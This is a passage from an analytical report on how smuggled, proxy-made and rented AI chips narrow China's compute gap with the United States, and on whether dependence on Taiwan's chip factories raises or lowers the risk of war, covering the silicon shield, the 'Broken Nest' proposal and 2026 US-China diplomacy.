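The police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence in connection with the declarations, but they warned her for giving them inaccurate information. They are still investigating six other people and Megaspeed.

### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei may have gained more computing power by using a proxy to deceive TSMC than China gained from all its smuggled chips. The dies TSMC made for the proxy were enough for chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100 equivalents.

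Huawei cannot have turned all the dies into working chips so far, because ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese chip designers combined is only 904,000 H100e. Some dies fail during packaging, and each finished chip needs scarce high-bandwidth memory. But even half of the dies would provide almost as much compute as the smuggled chips.

TSMC alerted the US government to a possible violation in October 2024. The following April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. BIS's newer rules for chip factories will probably make it hard for Huawei to get more dies from TSMC the same way, so Huawei will eventually use up the ones it has.

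### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips abroad until November 2026, although Washington would not let them buy any. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. The Financial Times found that the two companies moved more of this work to Singapore and Malaysia after Washington tightened its controls in April 2025, as TechSpot reports.

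Chinese companies probably rent chips inside the United States too, but much less is known about that. The Carnegie Endowment thinks they prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

For a frontier lab, a rented cluster may be more useful than the same number of smuggled chips. Smugglers often sell a few hundred at a time to many different buyers, and the customer for the $120 million order was a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. A big data centre can offer enough connected chips for a large training run. But Washington can cut off rented chips far more easily than chips already in China.

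Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent differ more than 13-fold. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million, and subtracting what American frontier labs use leaves 11 million. Further deductions leave about 9 million that anyone might rent. That is an unrealistic upper bound, because it assumes Chinese companies rent every available chip. King's lower figure, 670,000, comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true number is probably close to that. ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million.

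Nobody has a good count of the chips Chinese companies rent overseas, because the cloud companies that might know don't publish one and, as far as King is aware, don't tell the US government either. A rented chip never crosses China's border, so it leaves no customs record there. BIS gave no figure when it announced its new rule on remote access, but the rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, so BIS may soon have better information than anyone outside the industry.

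The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies could have remote access to about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 (range 680,000 to 1.46 million). It projects 2.8 million a year later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The rule therefore threatens future growth more than current use. The projected increase in 2027 is about twice Huawei's expected output for 2026. BIS may still approve some of that increase, and smaller rentals need no licence.

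### How far leakage narrows the gap

If 72% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide are in the United States, American data centres have about 14.4 million. The table's total for China's compute is based on ChinaTalk's medians, with Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips.

| Compute available to China | H100e | US compute ÷ China's |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-designed chips | 1.4 million | 10.6 |
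| With smuggled chips | 2.0 million | 7.1 |
| With smuggled and rented chips | 3.1 million | 4.7 |

Smuggled and rented chips together more than double China's compute, but the United States still has nearly five times as much. At the growth rates used earlier, they shorten China's lag by about four months, with each contributing roughly half. That is a large reduction, since most measured lags are between four and seven months. Epoch AI's range for smuggling alone corresponds to a reduction of one to four months.

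Leakage on this scale weakens the premise that advanced chips don't spread, but doesn't overturn it. Moving chips to China takes money, middlemen and months of work, and the buyer gets only as many as the smuggler can obtain.

The prices are also evidence independent of what Chinese lab leaders say. Buyers who pay twice the normal price for an H100, or join a risky scheme to get one, must expect a lot from the extra compute. But the premium cannot show that compute holds Chinese labs back more than methods do, because there is no comparable market for a rival's unpublished research. Some of the buyers, like the appliance maker, are also not AI labs.

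Restricting rentals could make smuggling more profitable. If many data centres fail to get licences to keep serving Chinese customers, companies that lose their rented clusters will have to wait for Huawei to supply chips, seek Beijing's permission to import H200s or bid against one another for smuggled chips.

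## Taiwan: whether dependence on its chip factories raises or lowers the risk of war

Almost every chip that Chinese companies smuggle, rent or import began in a Taiwanese factory, as did almost every chip in American data centres. China claims the self-governing island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The argument that chips give America a lasting advantage therefore depends on those factories continuing to run. One reader of *Why America Wins* told the AI Futures Project that its scenario did not include a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, after which "all bets would be off".

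### How much depends on Taiwan

TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* estimates that about 90% of the advanced logic chips AI needs are made in Taiwan, which leaves about 10% for TSMC's Arizona factories, Samsung and others. In January 2026, the Arizona chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Ben Thompson's *TSMC Risk* in Stratechery. At that time, Taiwan also supplied 94% of US imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells, according to the research firm Chmura.

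Dependence on Taiwan extends beyond processors. Nvidia's Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers there, according to *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Sherry Hsiao. A new chip factory in Arizona would not replace those suppliers.

The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, and Trump has spoken of half the chipmaking business. In February 2026 Taiwan said that moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States was "impossible". The administration's 40% target is a much smaller quantity, but Hsiao still doubts that the Arizona factories will expand soon enough to matter, because the expansion is short of labour and water. Taiwan's government also directs TSMC not to export its most advanced processes. Thompson thinks Trump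 has a point in complaining that Taiwan uses TSMC as leverage to make sure the United States defends it.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, but he expected this spending to add almost nothing to supply in 2026, a little in 2027 and significant amounts only in 2028 and 2029. Those estimates assume that TSMC is building in peacetime with its own engineers. If Taiwan's factories were lost, Nvidia would have to turn to Samsung or Intel, and getting a chip to work on another company's process also takes years. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, calculates that a major disruption of the chip trade with Taiwan would raise the price American producers pay for logic chips by 59%, but paying more would not quickly replace the lost supply of the most advanced chips.

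### What a halt would do to each side's compute

A rough calculation shows how unequal this dependence has become. Suppose Taiwanese production stopped completely for two years from the end of 2026, and that both countries would otherwise have kept adding compute at recent rates.

Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, and Google's TPUs add about 8 million at their third-quarter rate. If 72% of these chips go to the United States, it gains about 22 million H100e a year. Chinese designers produce about 1.1 million a year, nearly all without new processors from Taiwan, and smugglers brought in another 480,000 or so in 2025. Rented chips could add 1.8 million in 2027, according to a projection the Institute for Progress made before Washington restricted rentals. The table is based on the assumption that the halt removes 90% of every supply except China's own.

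| New compute over two years (H100e) | No halt | Halt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45 million | 4.5 million | 90% |
| China, own production and smuggling | 3.2 million | 2.3 million | 27% |
| China, with new rentals as well | 6.8 million | 2.7 million | 61% |

Without new rentals, the American lead in new compute would shrink from 14-fold to twofold. This calculation favors China because it leaves out everything else a war might interrupt, such as smuggled Korean memory and imported materials for SMIC. It also leaves out growth in output, which would make the American loss larger.

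Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would nearly equalise US and Chinese supplies of new chips, but most of the existing gap would remain because the chips already in data centres would keep working. By the end of 2026 the United States should have about 37 million H100e and Chinese companies about 4.7 million, counting smuggled and rented chips, an eightfold gap. After two years without Taiwan's factories, the gap would be about sixfold, instead of growing to tenfold.

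A halt could narrow the compute gap and still lengthen China's lag, because it would also sharply slow progress at the frontier. By the formula used earlier, a sixfold gap means a lag of about 19 months if American compute grows only about 6% a year, while a tenfold gap at normal growth means 11 or 12 months. China would be closer in ability but would need longer to cover the remaining distance. The formula has overstated China's lag before, so the exact figures are unreliable.

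### The case that chip rivalry makes war more likely

Thompson has made the best-known version of this case. When Trump barred Huawei from using TSMC in 2020, Thompson warned that cutting China off would weaken a deterrent to war, since the United States and China both needed the factories and a war would probably destroy some of them. He repeated the warning in February 2025 in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. By then Chinese companies were learning to manage with SMIC's chips, while the American AI industry had come to depend completely on TSMC.

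Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, reached the same conclusion from a different starting point. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), he wants to use the threat of losing Taiwan's chips to deter an invasion, and he argues that export controls weaken that threat. The more chips Washington withholds in peacetime, the less China has left to lose in a war. He adds that if Chinese substitutes fail, seizing Taiwan's industry could start to look like the only way to catch up. On his account, the controls are dangerous whether China's chip programme succeeds or fails, though progress at Huawei reduces the danger that China would invade to catch up.

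Washington has since tightened its chip restrictions. Under rules in force from November 19, 2026, TSMC is halting some Chinese orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers will mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

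The deterrent might have faded even without the controls. In an earlier passage that Econlib quotes, Thompson said it would end whenever China developed its own technology, "whether now or many years from now". China was already investing heavily in chips before the AI boom. The controls have probably led China to develop its own technology sooner, but nobody has measured how much sooner.

Thompson also argues that the controls could give China a reason to attack early. He says waiting has favoured China for years because its military and industrial strength keeps growing relative to America's. But if the United States were about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, and China were cut off from the chips to match it, waiting would become the riskier choice. In January 2026 he wrote that China's best strategy would then be to take TSMC "off the board", which missiles could do without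 an invasion.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to AI projects in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state that sees a rival reaching for a monopoly on advanced AI to sabotage the rival's project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They think mutual fear of sabotage could keep both sides from racing for dominance. A strike on TSMC would extend that logic to the supply chain, but it would be a much cruder tool because it would hurt every company that buys advanced chips, including those in China, and would not stop data centres that were already running.

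A strike would also be hard to time. If China waited until an American lab clearly had a decisive system, the lab would still have that system and the chips to run it after the strike. To help China much, the strike would have to come years earlier, when Beijing could not be sure that any such system was coming. Chinese models are also only four to seven months behind American ones, so China doesn't look permanently shut out and has little reason to gamble. A much longer lag, or proof that AI had changed the military balance, would make Thompson's scenario more plausible.

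His remedy is to let Chinese companies, including Huawei, have TSMC make their chips and buy Nvidia's best ones, while stopping sales of chipmaking machines to China. He accepts that this would "unleash China in terms of AI". By the earlier estimate, three million H200s would shorten China's lag by only about three and a half months, so the United States could restore some dependence without losing its lead. But Beijing would have to agree. It has held back most of the H200s Washington approved, and according to Hsiao, its regulators are considering a ban on Chinese companies using foreign factories for advanced chips.

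### The silicon shield

The belief that chips protect Taiwan dates to at least 2000, when the journalist Craig Addison wrote about a "silicon shield". In the original argument, as McKinney describes it, Taiwan's chips were like Kuwait's oil, a resource so important that the United States would fight to protect it. In a later version, China needs the chips too and would hurt itself by attacking.

Export controls weaken the Chinese half of the shield, as Thompson says, but the AI boom has strengthened the American half, because the United States has far more to lose than it did in 2020. Moving factories to Arizona would reverse that. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* nevertheless recommends moving some production out of Taiwan, after a tabletop exercise in which players found no good short-term response to losing Taiwan's chips. In the exercise, the side that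 could best withstand the disruption had the advantage.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026). That includes lost trade and shipping as well as chips, and the loss of AI chips would be a minor part of the cost to China.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. They capture chips that a company buys inside other products. Suppose a carmaker spends 2% of its revenue on chips and 10% on electronic parts, and the makers of those parts spend 30% of their revenue on chips. The carmaker's exposure is then 2% + (10% × 30%) = 5%, more than twice what its own chip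 purchases suggest. For a whole economy, the calculation continues through every layer of suppliers:

x = (I − A)⁻¹ × d

Here A is the table of each industry's purchases per dollar of its output, d is what final customers buy, x is the total output needed to supply them, and I is the identity matrix. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, used global tables of this kind to show that American industry depends on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, far more than ordinary trade figures suggest.

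Epoch AI used input-output tables to trace the effects of a shock to Taiwan's chip supply and of a decoupling of economies. In a Taiwan scenario, the modeller cuts the island's chip supply and traces the shortage through the industries that buy the chips, directly or inside other goods. The method's usual weakness is that it assumes each product always needs the same inputs, so a factory cannot redesign its product around a different chip. This tends to exaggerate the damage from long disruptions more than from short ones.

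China is more exposed than the United States because its factories put chips into so much of the world's electronics. Vision of Humanity reports that more than half of Taiwan's chip exports still go to China. According to a post on SemiWiki, a confidential 2022 report for the American chip industry estimated that losing Taiwan's chips could cut US output by 11% and China's by more.

The 2.7-fold figure and the table above can both be right, because they measure different things. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would hurt China's economy more than America's, but it would hurt America's AI industry more than China's. Thompson's argument therefore holds for AI chips, while the shield still protects Taiwan through the ordinary chips in phones, cars and appliances. Chinese leaders worried about jobs and growth should be deterred, but they might accept the economic damage if they are convinced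 that AI will decide the balance of power.

### Could China use the factories?

An invader that captured TSMC's factories probably couldn't keep them running, because they need parts and service from the Dutch lithography company ASML and other foreign suppliers. Taiwanese officials have used this to argue that nobody needs to destroy the factories. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML can also switch off its most advanced machines remotely. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that these machines might deter a war over Taiwan that aircraft carriers would not prevent.

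McKinney, however, thinks Chinese engineers would eventually get captured factories to work well enough, since they have already got more out of older lithography machines than many experts expected. A remote switch also needs a connection, and China could cut the fifteen undersea cables that link Taiwan to the internet before an attack. He therefore wants Taiwan to secure a satellite network that is harder to jam.

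Making the factories useless to an invader removes a reason to seize them, but it does not reduce the risk of war in Thompson's other scenario, in which China wants the factories gone.

### The "Broken Nest" proposal

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed that Taiwan promise to wreck its own chip industry if China invaded. They doubted that the United States could still stop an invasion by force. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China aimed to take the island in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond.

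McKinney and Harris therefore propose deterrence by punishment, which means threatening consequences that would make even a successful invasion not worthwhile. Taiwan would announce that it would destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, perhaps using an automatic mechanism so that nobody could back out. The United States would plan to evacuate the engineers, and its allies would prepare to stop selling chips to China. Taiwan could also aim missiles at SMIC's factory in Shanghai. They cite Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines to deter Nazi Germany.

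Besides making these threats, Washington would reassure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing could leave Taiwan alone without fearing it would lose the island. McKinney and Harris admitted that their strategy assumes China could probably conquer Taiwan, and that no single punishment would be enough.

Few people in Taipei or Washington liked the idea. Taiwan's defence minister said the country would not let the United States blow up TSMC, though the proposal was for Taiwan to do it. Michèle Flournoy, a former US defence official, objected that losing TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replied that an invasion would already have done enormous damage, and that a threat deters only if it makes the bad outcome certain. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, in The National Interest, pointed out that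 Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, so wrecking the factories would help China during the war. It favoured a chip embargo instead.

Events since 2021 have weakened both ideas. McKinney and Harris described TSMC as China's most important chip supplier when China made only 6% of the chips it used. Washington has since imposed much of the embargo in peacetime, and a penalty already in force cannot deter China. Destroying the factories would still cripple Chinese electronics, but in AI it would now harm the United States far more than China.

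"Broken Nest" also conflicts with Thompson's fear that Beijing's best move is to destroy TSMC. If that is right, a Taiwanese promise to destroy it would not deter China and might even be welcome. The proposal works only if China values the factories' output more than denying that output to the United States, which was easier to believe in 2021 than it is now.

### What Beijing has said it wants

The Chinese Communist Party wanted Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips. Hsiao argues that the AI race has therefore changed Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing. She adds that a ban on using the island's factories would make little sense if Xi wanted Taiwan for them. China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which published a rebuttal of "Broken Nest" in December 2021, said that unification was definitely not about TSMC.

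That office has an obvious interest in saying so, but the history supports it. McKinney accepts the history but distinguishes China's motive for claiming Taiwan from a decision to invade. China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and hasn't invaded because the costs looked too high, and chips can change the costs and benefits of invading even if they aren't the reason for the claim. He points to Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist and former government research official, who called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC. Her remark shows that at least one well-connected person has thought about it, but it isn't evidence of a plan.

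The preventive-war argument has even less documentary support. Thompson deduces it from what would be rational for China in a future that may not happen. His claim about dependence has better evidence, because trade figures and licensing rules show what each side would lose. But how heavily Xi weighs those losses is also a guess.

### Chips and Taiwan in the diplomacy of 2026

When Xi met Trump in Beijing in May, he called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. Before they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026) suggested that the subject would get less attention. At that meeting, Xi told Trump to do "the right thing" and avoid "great turbulence", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

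Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) reports that, according to Xinhua, Trump answered that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Hours earlier, Taiwan's government had said that the island was not the focus of the talks. American officials have long used the phrase "does not support", but Beijing would prefer them to say that the United States opposes independence. Trump's reported answer is also close to the reassurance that McKinney and Harris recommended.

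Taipei and Washington have used trade policy to tie chips more openly to Taiwan's position. In June, Taiwanese officials were considering much stricter controls on AI chip sales to China, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Exporting such chips without American permission was not a crime in Taiwan, which made smuggling hard to prosecute, but tougher rules risked a rebuke from Beijing. By November, under a trade agreement with Washington, the economy ministry planned to align its rules with the US rule covering foreign goods made with American technology. The aim, according to Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026), is to keep Taiwan from becoming a loophole. These steps make Taiwan a more active partner in the controls, whether or not they affect its shield.

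The new American limits on rented chips and on TSMC's Chinese orders took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The two presidents were friendly in public, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip curbs among the main tests of the détente, along with an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington.
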